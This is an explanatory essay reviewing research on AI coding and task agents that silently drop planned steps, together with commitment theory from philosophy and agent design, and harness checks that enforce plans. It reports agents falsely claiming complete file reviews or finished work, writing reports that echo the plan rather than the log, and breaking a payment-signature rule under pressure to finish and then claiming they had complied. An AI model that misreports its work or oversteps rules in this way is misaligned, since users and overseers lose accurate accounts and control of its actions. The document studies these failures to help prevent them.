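*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked for such experiences in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A classifier built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. From these it extracted 6,623 passages, each describing one failure. In 763 of the passages (11.5%), the agent had departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan it had shared with the user. The researchers paraphrase one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

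The 11.5% is a share of the 6,623 complaint passages, which leave out every task that nobody posted about. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents depart from their plans, and Mittal and colleagues don't claim that it does. People post about what annoys them, most of the larger communities are about coding, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in a hand-checked sample. The category also doesn't exactly match silent abandonment. It includes departures from a course that the agent never stated, and some skipped steps will have been classified as "premature termination" (4.5%) or as false reports of what the agent did (10.3%).

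The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure. The number of participants who had experienced a failure had almost no correlation with how often it came up on Reddit (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

The survey is more informative about checking. Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated false reports of completed work as serious and hard to notice, and stopping early as one of the less serious failures. The lower rating for stopping early seems reasonable, since a user who receives half a document can ask for the rest. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't show how often people catch each failure.

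### How people judge promises

Someone who can't easily check an agent's work has to judge its statements by reading them. People do this poorly with each other. In *Promises and lies*, Chen and Houser (2016) used a game in which one player could keep a safe $10 or give it up to team up with a second player, who could then share the gains or take everything. Without communication, 24% of the first players took the risk. When the second player could send a non-binding handwritten note beforehand, 68% did so in one version of the game and 52% in another.

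Chen and Houser then recruited 93 students who had not played and paid them to guess from the notes what the writers had done. The students classed 62 of the 80 notes as promises. On average, they expected writers to keep 71% of these promises, but the writers kept 58%. The students' guesses about individual promises were right 53% of the time, no better than chance.

The students also relied on the wrong signs. They trusted longer promises more, by about three percentage points for every ten extra words, but writers were no more likely to keep them. Writers kept only 32% of the promises that mentioned money, while the students expected them to keep 71%.

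The students were right that a promise signals cooperation, because writers who made one cooperated more often than those who did not (58% against 33%). *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* found a similar link in an experiment on the same question, but a control treatment without promises cast doubt on whether promising was the cause.

The overestimate of 13 points comes from one game with a strong temptation to cheat, and it is barely statistically significant with only 62 promises. It may not apply to agents' plans, which are a different kind of text and whose readers are not strangers making a single guess. Length is still a worrying cue to rely on, because a language model can easily write a long and detailed plan.

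A regular user could learn from experience how far to trust an agent's plans, but only by finding out which steps it skipped. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much that information matters, although it studied language models predicting people. In the study, 42 people played a repeated game against AI agents and could say before each round whether they would cooperate. Eight models then predicted each choice from the player's statement and the earlier choices in that game. When players announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, the models gave them a 69% chance of keeping their word, but the players kept it only 40% of the time.

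Adding the conversations from earlier rounds lowered the prediction to 60%. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave the models a record pairing each earlier statement with what the player then did, the prediction fell to 40%, matching the players' behaviour. The comparison used 53 rounds, and nobody has shown that the same record would correct a human reader. But even without the record, the models could see what the players had chosen in earlier rounds, whereas a user who reads only an agent's messages can't see which steps it carried out.

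### Trust after a broken promise

There is little direct evidence on how people react when an AI agent breaks a promise. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) reports a small trial in which three people each traded resources with two language-model agents. In round 10, both agents withheld everything they had promised. Trading continued and settled at a fluctuating level. The researchers call this resilience, but three participants can't establish much, and they may have kept trading because both agents broke their promises at once, leaving nobody else to trade with.

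Experiments with robots are larger, but most concern failures rather than broken promises. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after it succeeded and dropped to 57.0 after a scripted failure. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again, compared with 63% after two.

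According to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply when a robot promises to do better and breaks that promise than after simpler attempts to repair the relationship. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of how AI systems apologise, reports that when a system repeatedly failed to improve, neither an apology nor any other approach tested fully restored trust.

An explanation seems to help restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a game with a robot that broke their trust at one point. The robot gave half of them an explanation, and their average trust score had nearly recovered by the end, at 7.89. The average for the other half reached only 6.21. The sample is small, but the result favours announcing a change of plan over leaving the user to discover it without a reason.

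These experiments all made the failure obvious. An agent that silently skips a step may keep trust it would have lost if the user had known, so a developer who measured only users' trust could miss the problem.

Users who discover that an agent skipped a step may keep using agents but spend more time checking their work. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. The respondents were frequent users, though, so they were unlikely to include people who had given up on agents after a bad experience. After false reports, participants tended to propose checking the agent's work by hand. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its assigned task, began reviewing every change before saving it instead of trusting the agent's summary. A Reddit user who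 supervises most of an agent's actions complained that the job takes several times longer than doing it alone.

### Final reports that resemble the plan

Most users read the agent's final message but not the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb, and a small study in which software engineers paid less attention as a task went on. The two researchers compared the final message with the plan and the log of tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions, about 83% of which used Claude Code.

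On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. Some omissions are unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and readers don't want a list of every file the agent opened. The figure may also slightly understate how much agents report, since a session can contain several requests and the last message may cover only the last of them.

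Readers can't tell from the amount of detail in a report whether the agent strayed from its plan. The researchers had a model reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone. It scored 0.202 on average, where 1 is perfect, and the score had practically no correlation with how far the agent had strayed.

To find out whether reports lean towards the plan, they defined an index:

Rep = *C*(*R*, *P*) − *C*(*R*, *L*)

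Here *R* is the sequence of steps in the report, *P* the sequence in the plan and *L* the sequence in the log. *C*(*R*, *P*) is the share of the report's steps that also occur in the plan in the same order, and *C*(*R*, *L*) is the same share for the log. As before, the comparison uses six broad types of action.

Suppose the billing agent had reported editing the program, running tests and editing the documentation. The plan lists all three steps in that order, so *C*(*R*, *P*) is 1. The log contains one read and one edit, so only one of the three reported steps has a match and *C*(*R*, *L*) is 1/3. The index is therefore 2/3. If the agent had reported only the edit it made, the report would match the plan and the log equally well, and the index would be 0.

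Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. They tended to be closer to the log when the agent had kept to the plan, and closer to the plan when the agent had strayed furthest from it. The index rose by about 0.77 from sessions that followed the whole plan to sessions that followed none of it, or by 0.73 after adjusting for the lengths of the three records.

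This is a correlation, and the researchers say their data can't explain it. The model may have written its report from the plan, or the two may resemble each other because both repeat the wording of the user's request, but the developer gets a misleading account either way.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but the model they used to judge the claims failed a check against a human reader. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support in the logs for 67%, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. They therefore conclude only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the model's overall figure of 35.3%. One claim the person found unsupported was "Created PR #117" (a proposal to merge code), from a session in which the agent had only inspected existing test results and configuration files.

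### Claims to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a claim that software can check, so they did not have to judge claims against a long log. They asked agents to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release, and to state what the review had covered. A program then checked which files had entered the model's context. The test was lenient, because a file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared there.

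The researchers tested 12 models on five such tasks. Eight were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each running in its maker's own command-line software, and four were open-weight models running in Claude Code. They ran each model 20 times per task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Each set of files contained one to four planted defects. All the files fitted in every model's context window, so lack of space can't explain why an agent left some unread.

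| Files read and what the agent reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 did not mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and falsely claimed a complete review in only 8. Claude Opus 5's misleading reports, which came from 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, all falsely claimed a complete review.

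Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed even more, but their users knew there were still files to check.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, more runs covered every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews still did not disclose that they were incomplete.

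Training against false claims may not have solved the problem either. OpenAI says it reduced such claims in o3, an earlier model, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The review tasks were possible to complete, though, so they may not resemble the tasks OpenAI trained on.

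These rates shouldn't be read as typical of all agent work. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against those models. Another Claude model judged what each report claimed, but the record of which files an agent had read did not depend on any model's judgement.

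### From a dropped step to a false method section

The method section of a scientific paper does the same job as the billing agent's closing message, but more people read it and they rely on it for longer. Suppose an agent writes a plan to measure how accurately a program sorts medical images, runs into trouble, and then writes the paper. The right-hand column shows what happens if it writes the method section from its plan.

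| Plan | Log | Method section |
|---|---|---|
| Train the program five times from different random starting points | One training run finished and four ran out of memory | We trained the program five times. |
| Choose the settings using a separate set of images | The agent chose the settings using the final test images | We chose the settings on a separate set of images. |
| Report the average accuracy | The log contains one accuracy figure | Average accuracy was 91%. |

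The agent only has to change "will train" to "trained" in its plan, whereas writing the section from the log would mean working through hundreds of commands, some of which compaction may have removed from the context. The 91% came from an actual run, so a reader who only checks the output files for it will find it. But it is not an average, and it is probably too high because the agent picked the settings that did best on the test images.

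Studies of research agents suggest that errors of this kind are common, but don't show how often they come from the plan. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in agent-written papers, summarises earlier work. MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. *Into the Unknown* attributed most of the 114 integrity failures it recorded to work the agent claimed but never did, or to numbers that contradicted the evidence. *Beyond fabrication* warns that nearly all of this evidence comes from expert reviewers or a single judging model, and that researchers rarely checked those judgements against independent human labels.

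Agents can make work hard to reproduce in two ways. First, the same agent with the same plan can make different tool calls on each attempt. In the example, a second attempt might complete three training runs. Researchers can deal with this by repeating the task and reporting the spread of results, and each attempt can still have an accurate report.

Somebody who follows the stated method may also not get the stated result. If an agent's paper reports a score of 91% averaged over five training runs, with settings chosen on separate images, but the agent trained the program only once, a colleague who follows the reported method might get 84%. The colleague can't tell from the paper whether the mistake is theirs or the agent's. Running the agent again won't resolve this, even if it is made perfectly repeatable, because it would then write the same false method section every time. If somebody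 kept the log, with the original commands and data, the colleague could repeat the single training run and see where the 91% came from.

### One test announced, five tests run

A method section can also mislead when the agent did more than it announced. *Beyond fabrication* mentions two case studies from 2026 in which agents reported their results selectively rather than inventing them.

Suppose a company has tried a new reminder letter in five regions and asks an AI agent whether the letter makes customers pay sooner. The agent announces that it will test the effect in one region at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false positive (finding an effect where there is none). It then runs the test in all five regions and reports only the strongest result, as if it had run no other tests.

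If the letter has no effect anywhere, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The regions have different customers, so the tests are independent, and the chance that all five find nothing is the product of the separate chances:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226

or 22.6%. The reader believes that the risk was 5%, but it was more than four times as high. If the five tests had instead been different analyses of the same customers, their results would tend to agree, and the risk would usually be lower than 22.6% but still above 5%.

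Every number in the report could be correct. The agent ran the test it describes, and the report matches the announcement, so a reader who compares the two will find nothing wrong. Only the log shows the other four tests. If the agent had disclosed them, the company could have required each test to pass at the 1% level, which would have kept the overall risk of a false positive at about 4.9%. Registering the analysis in advance would also have helped, but only if somebody then compared the registered plan with the log.

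The company may now send the letter to every customer. If it first repeats the test in a new region exactly as reported, it has a 5% chance of finding the effect again, because that is how often a single honest test of a useless letter produces a false positive.

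## When an agent should drop or change its plan

The agent that tested the letter in five regions would have done nothing wrong if it had told the company about all five tests. Agents often find good reasons to change a plan while they work, and an agent that ignored those reasons would be as unreliable as one that silently drops steps. In the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists began working out which reasons are good enough, though they were thinking of people and much simpler programs.

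### Why a plan should resist change

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a company's database to a new server, and the agent decides to copy the tables one at a time over a weekend. In *Rational Planning Agency*, the philosopher Michael Bratman says that such a plan settles a question about the future, so the agent can stop deliberating about it. The plan also raises smaller questions, such as which program to use for the copying, and rules out some of the answers, such as a program too slow to finish by Sunday night.

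According to a review of Michael Bratman's essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. He also thinks they have to fill in the details when the time comes, and that their plans have to fit with one another and with what they believe about the world.

The case for this resistance is that thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* that a major role of an agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it must do. An agent that reconsidered the whole migration after every table would lose that benefit. In their design, the agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless they look important enough to consider.

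### Three reasons to give up a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, stated the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. A slightly revised version of their definition appears in Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), *On Acting Together*. Agent *x* has a persistent goal *p*, held for reason *q*, if three things are true:

(BEL *x* ¬*p*)

(GOAL *x* ◇*p*)

(UNTIL [(BEL *x* *p*) ∨ (BEL *x* □¬*p*) ∨ (BEL *x* ¬*q*)] (GOAL *x* ◇*p*))

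BEL means the agent believes something, and GOAL means the agent wants it. The symbol ◇ means "at some point from now on", □ means "always from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". So the agent believes *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that the reason *q* no longer holds.

The fax log in the migration is an old table of sent faxes. Here *p* might be "the new server has a copy of the fax log", and *q* might be "the company's programs need the fax log". The agent may stop trying once it has copied the table, finds that copying is impossible, or learns that the programs don't need it.

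The list does not include distraction or a summary that left the step out. By this definition, the billing agent had no good reason to skip the tests. Nothing in the example prevented it from running them, and when it ended its turn, the user still needed to know whether the fix worked.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), let the designer choose the conditions for giving up an intention. They define three kinds of commitment to an intended outcome *φ*. They write "optional ◇*φ*" to mean that *φ* comes true in at least one of the futures open to the agent.

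Suppose that halfway through the weekend, the migration agent learns either that no program has used the fax log for three years or that the log is too damaged to read. The table shows how each kind of agent would respond to each discovery.

| Commitment | Keeps the intention until | Fax log is unused | Fax log is unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(*φ*) | Copies it | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | BEL(*φ*) or ¬BEL(optional ◇*φ*) | Copies it | Gives up |
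| Open-minded | BEL(*φ*) or ¬GOAL(optional ◇*φ*) | Depends on the goal | Gives up |

The blind agent stops only when it believes it has succeeded. The single-minded agent also stops when it no longer believes success is possible, but an unused table is still possible to copy, so it carries on. The open-minded agent asks whether the copy is still a goal. If the only purpose of the migration was to keep the company's programs running, it leaves the fax log behind. If the company also has to keep old records for its auditors, the goal stands and the agent copies the table. (It gives up on the unreadable table because, in this theory, an agent can't have a goal that it believes to be impossible.)

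The open-minded agent saves the most work but also needs to know the most. It can tell from the access records whether a log is unused, but to judge whether the log is unneeded, it has to know what the company wants, and the user may never have mentioned the auditors. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. It could leave out the fax log, but it wouldn't switch to a different copying program halfway through.

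All these conditions share the weakness of depending on what the agent believes. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent that can't put off its intentions forever will eventually believe it has succeeded. To prove that it really succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true. The coding agents that claimed complete reviews after leaving files unread show how badly that assumption can fail. A developer applying the theory would do better to check tool results, such as whether the row counts on the two servers match.

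### How often to reconsider

Even with a definition of when to give up a plan, an agent must still decide how often to check whether that definition is met. Bratman conjectured that designers of planning programs could judge a habit of sticking to plans purely by its consequences, which experiments can measure. He preferred a more restricted standard for people.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. In Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid, delivering tiles to holes for points and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets. An agent's success depended on how fast the world changed, how often the agent reconsidered, how much information it had and how reliably its actions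 worked.

Pollack repeated and extended these experiments in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer environment. The agent could now run out of fuel, build stockpiles, and earn extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole, so it had more to think about. Planning had a downside because the world kept changing while the agent deliberated. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent needs to move one square.

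The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at nine of the 11 rates, all but the slowest and the fastest. As the world changed faster, the difference grew and then shrank.

Pollack explains the pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent usually has time to consider every new option, so ignoring some of them helps little. As the world speeds up, deliberation does more harm because holes vanish while the agent is thinking. But in a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents scored very poorly.

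Beyond a certain point, extra commitment brought no gain. The benefit also came from saving time on deliberation, so an agent that could reconsider instantly would have much less reason to be bold. In the migration, little changes over the weekend except what the agent itself learns. It makes sense for the agent to reconsider when a tool result contradicts the plan or before a step it can't undo, but not after every table.

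Tileworld leaves out the harm that dropping a plan can do to others. Nobody relies on the agent to fill a hole, so an agent that abandons one loses only its own points.

### When somebody relies on the plan

The migration agent tells the user, "If you stop all changes to the old database on Friday, I'll have every table on the new server by Sunday night." The user arranges for a technician to wipe the old server on Monday.

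John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) sets out the classic conditions for a promise. It must concern the speaker's own future action. The listener must want that action, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker must intend to do it, and their words must count as taking on an obligation. Tang and colleagues note in their work on empty commitments that a promise also presupposes that the speaker can perform the act.

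A promise differs from a report of an intention because it creates the obligation. "Let me check the log" rarely creates one, since the user usually has no stake in which file the agent opens next. The sentence about Sunday night does create one, at least as the user understands it.

Whether a language model can intend anything is harder to settle. *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh published in 1999, avoids the question by evaluating commitments in the world and not in any agent's mind. In his later work, Singh writes a commitment as a relation with four parts:

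C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

In a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor some result (the consequent) if a condition (the antecedent) holds. Here, the agent (the debtor) owes it to the user (the creditor) to have every table on the new server by Sunday night if the user stops all changes on Friday. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, lists the operations that change a commitment.

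| Operation | In the migration |
|---|---|
| Create | The agent makes the offer about Sunday night. |
| Detach | The user stops all changes on Friday, so the agent now owes the copies unconditionally. |
| Discharge | The agent copies every table. |
| Cancel | The agent decides by itself to leave out the fax log. |
| Release | The user tells the agent that it can leave out the fax log. |
| Delegate | The agent gives the copying to a second agent but remains ultimately responsible. |

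An agent can cancel its own commitment or the user can release it, and the servers may end up in the same state either way. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* summarises a life cycle in which a release terminates the commitment. Cancelling also terminates the commitment if the user has not yet done their part, but violates it if they have. The agent could therefore have withdrawn its offer on Thursday without breaking its word. By Saturday, cancelling would be a violation because the user has stopped all changes. The user also needs to know about the fax log before the technician comes.

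Levesque and colleagues reach a similar rule by asking what holds a team together. In their example, driver B follows driver A until B recognises the way home. If A realises that they don't know where B lives, A's private intention doesn't stop them from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. Even two considerate drivers can go wrong, because B may interpret an unexpected turn as a sign that A has given up.

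Their solution changes what a team member owes the others. An agent that privately discovers that the shared goal is achieved or impossible gives up the goal, but must then keep trying to communicate the discovery until the whole team shares that belief. The theory assumes that the message can always get through, but a user who is asleep won't see it.

It also treats the unused table differently from the unreadable one. If the agent can't read the fax log, it may stop trying to copy it but must tell the user. If the agent only concludes that there is no longer a reason to copy it, the joint goal stands until both parties believe this. Levesque and colleagues describe that shared belief as an agreement to dissolve the commitment. An agent can therefore be open-minded about its private intentions, but it needs the user's consent to drop a shared one as pointless.

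Users would not want to approve every small change. Codex announces its next steps so often that it would be unusable if it had to ask for a release each time it changed one. An agent can change a step freely unless someone asked for that step or is relying on it, in which case the agent needs to give notice or obtain a release.

### When persistence does harm

An agent that will do anything to finish a task is dangerous in a different way. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they can't finish a job without breaking a rule. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven fictional organisations, including a payments company, a university and a regional health system. In each, a user hands over an everyday task and leaves. The agent can complete the task fully only by touching something protected, such as a payment that lacks a second signature. Nobody who could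 lift the rule is available, so the agent can comply only by doing part of the job and reporting back.

The researchers put the rule in an internal document that the task pointed to in one version, and in the user's request in another. They ran each version with and without a push to finish. The push consisted of instructions in the harness's system prompt to complete the task, a sentence in the user's message telling the agent not to stop until it was "fully done", and up to six automatic messages sending the agent back to work whenever it stopped early.

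| Where the rule appeared | Broke the rule, no push | Broke the rule, with push |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

These are averages over 12 open-weight models, and for document rules no model was close to the average. Without the push, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. The push raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 64.9% to 89.7%, while GLM 5.3's went from 0.5% to 1.0%.

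In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with the push, the agent had received the text of the rule in a tool result before it first used a work tool. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that had only one of its two required signatures. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised colleague, but the tool refused, so it stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automatic message, it noted that the emergency option was for payments the bank had returned, then used it anyway. In its report, it claimed to have followed the documentation. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the model followed it through all six messages.

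The instruction to continue seems to matter more than the extra chances to act. Half of the violations that occurred only with the push came before any automatic message arrived. In a separate test, the harness sent a bare notice without telling the agent to continue, and violations rose significantly in only one of 24 comparisons. That test used half as many tasks, though, so it could have missed small effects.

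A judging model read 178 of the violations that occurred only with the push. In 83% of them, the agent gave the user's goal as a reason for going ahead. But in 37, the agent broke the rule by mistake or while running what it thought was a test, so an agent under pressure to finish doesn't always break rules deliberately. In 60 of the 178, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied.

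Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between document rules and user rules to models favouring what arrives in the instructions. That is probably part of the reason, but the user's version also said which items the rule covered, whereas agents with the document had to work this out from the tools. The study used a single harness and no proprietary models. It also used prompts to push agents to persist, so it doesn't show what happens when developers train a model to do so.

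The finding conflicts with the usual fix for agents that announce a step and then stop. Some models in the study received the harness's standard instruction, "Don't stop with a plan — execute it", which is sensible for an agent that would otherwise end its turn without making the edit. In these scenarios, however, the instruction makes every early stop count as a failure, and so moves the agent towards blind commitment. Single-minded commitment alone wouldn't prevent the violations, because the emergency option made the payment possible. The agent also has to count an outcome as impossible if the only way to reach it is to break a rule.

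A model can follow rules without being overly cautious, at least in these tasks. Of the 12 models, GLM 5.3 broke the fewest rules, and it also had the highest rate of taking the action in control runs where no rule forbade it (94.3%).

### A test for a justified change

Three questions follow from these theories and results. An observer can ask them about any step an agent announced and then dropped or changed:

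1. Did the agent learn something after making the plan that shows the step is done, impossible by permitted means, no longer useful, or clearly worse than another option?
2. Did someone else ask for the step, or are they relying on it? If not, the agent may change it freely.
3. If so, did the agent tell them, with the reason, while they could still act on the news? Unless the step was done or impossible, did they also agree before the agent did anything hard to undo?

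The table applies the test to the two running examples.

| What the agent does | Justified? |
|---|---|
| Skips the billing tests and gives no reason | No. It learned nothing that made the tests impossible or pointless. |
| Finds that the documentation doesn't cover dates, and tells the user so in its closing message | Yes. The user can still ask for an update. |
| Opens the settings file instead of the log it mentioned, because an error message points there | Yes. Nobody was relying on its opening the log. |
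| Finds the fax log unreadable and tells the user on Saturday | Yes. The user can postpone the wiping of the old server. |
| Finds the fax log unused, leaves it out and says so on Tuesday | No. The technician wiped the old server on Monday. |

To answer the first question, the observer should check the log as well as the agent's explanation, because a model can invent a motive afterwards, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the fishing game. A tool result that came before the change is better evidence of a reason than a sentence written after it.

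If the user is away, the agent has to choose without an answer. Copying the fax log takes a few minutes and the user can delete the copy later, but wiping the only copy is permanent. The agent should therefore make the copy as promised and mention that the table looks unused. Carrying on with the half-signed payment would be hard to undo, so the agent should leave the money where it is and report that a signature is missing.

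## Making an agent keep to its plan

The billing agent had no good reason to skip the tests, and its harness didn't stop it. A developer can make the plan binding by having the harness enforce or check the steps, so that it either blocks a departure from the plan or makes the agent declare it. The table lists six methods from weakest to strongest and shows what each would do if the billing agent tried to finish after its edit without running the tests.

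| Method | What the harness does | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the plan | Copies the plan into the context again, but ends the turn anyway | Any skipped step |
| Status list | Shows the test run as "pending", but ends the turn anyway | Skipped steps, and steps the model marks as done without doing them |
| End-of-turn check | Finds the open steps and sends the agent back to work | Steps in the wrong order, and false "done" marks unless the harness checks the log |
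| Conditions on single actions | Holds the submission until the log contains a test run | Steps that no condition covers |
| User approval | Keeps the test step in force until the user agrees to drop it | Anything the user approves without understanding it |
| Program in control | Starts the test step itself | A poor plan, and steps that start but don't finish |

### Repeating the plan

The harness can remind the agent of its plan by copying the plan into the context every few steps. This doesn't check whether the agent follows the plan, so the agent can still skip a step. Liu and colleagues tested such reminders on four models and found a clear improvement in compliance for only one.

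General reminders to check one's work do somewhat better. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to verify their work, using seven models and tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. Three of these methods reminded agents during the run to check recent changes. On average, these three raised the share of solved tasks by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, and changed it by between −0.3 and +3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. The agents also wrote less text than they did without reminders.

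The agents usually acted after a reminder. On Terminal-Bench, they ran a command within two steps of 90% to 97% of the reminders in one design, but it wasn't always the right command. Kimi-K2.7-Code, for example, confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked invalid word substitutions in it.

### A list with a status for each step

The harness can also store the plan as a list with a status for each step. In *Omni-Workspace* (2026), a test of assistants that work with text, images, audio and video, the agent marks each requirement "todo", "done" or "blocked" and adds a note on its findings and any remaining gaps. The harness attaches the latest list to every request to the model, so it stays available however long the run gets. As in Codex, though, the model sets the statuses itself, and the run can end while items are still open.

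A "done" mark is only another statement by the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to check a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place and that the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the column it needed.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 235 of the agents' unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The largest group of these, 110 claims, presented work as complete when a requirement was unfinished. In one case, the user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, built the program successfully and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still used text boxes. The successful build did not show that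 every control had been changed.

Developers can make it harder for an agent to mark a step as done when it isn't. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical surroundings, an item becomes "supported" only if the model cites evidence for it. Software checks that the evidence is eligible, and the item is reopened if a later observation contradicts it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the harness sets the statuses itself and marks a step as done once it has verified the corresponding work order.

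The billing agent's harness could do the same for "run the tests" by looking for a completed test command in the log. "Update the documentation" is harder to check this way, because even adding a single space would count as an edit.

### Refusing to end the turn

A status list starts to bind the agent when the harness checks it before ending the turn. Some harnesses have no independent check at this point. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that the documentation for an open-source harness DeepSeek published in August 2026 describes completion as "worker self-declaration", with no independent evaluator.

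*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a harness for scientific agents that can run a check after the model has declared itself finished but before the run ends. Whatever the check returns goes back to the model, which then continues. A check on plan steps could work like this:

```
when the model sends a message with no tool call:
    for each step marked "done":
        if the log has no tool call that carried it out:
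            mark the step "pending"
    open = all steps marked "pending" or "in progress"
    if open is empty, or the agent needs an answer from the user,
       or the harness has already sent the agent back 3 times:
        end the turn
        show the user every open, blocked or cancelled step,
        with any reason the agent gave
    else:
        tell the model: "These steps are still open. Do each one,
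        or mark it blocked or cancelled and give the reason."
```

In the billing example, the message about the leap-year check would trigger this code. The harness would find the tests and the documentation still open and send the agent back to them. The agent might then run the tests and cancel the documentation step because the documentation doesn't cover dates. When the agent tried to finish again, the harness would end the turn and show the user why the agent canceled the step.

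The limit of three prevents an endless loop if, for example, the test program isn't installed. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness for long coding tasks in which an evaluator returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked", and a separate limit caps attempts, time or resources. The user can then tell a finished task from one that stopped at the limit. The message to the model also needs to let it mark a step as blocked, because some models broke rules when Lee and colleagues pushed them to finish at any cost.

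Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on such checks. Some of their designs rejected the agent's attempt to finish and sent it a message to keep working. Others passed the work to a critic and returned its findings to the agent. The critic was a separate, cheaper model that could run its own checks but not edit anything.

| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost relative to no intervention |
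|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting completion | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Review by a critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

They recommend the critic and advise against having the agent recheck its own work at the end. More work can also ruin a good result. In one run, the harness prompted an agent to recheck its work, and the agent pushed test content to the task's deployment branches, left it there and failed.

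However, these gates required general checking and did not test for open steps in a plan. A check that sends the agent back only when a step is open would probably add less overhead, because it would leave finished runs alone. It would also give the agent something specific to do.

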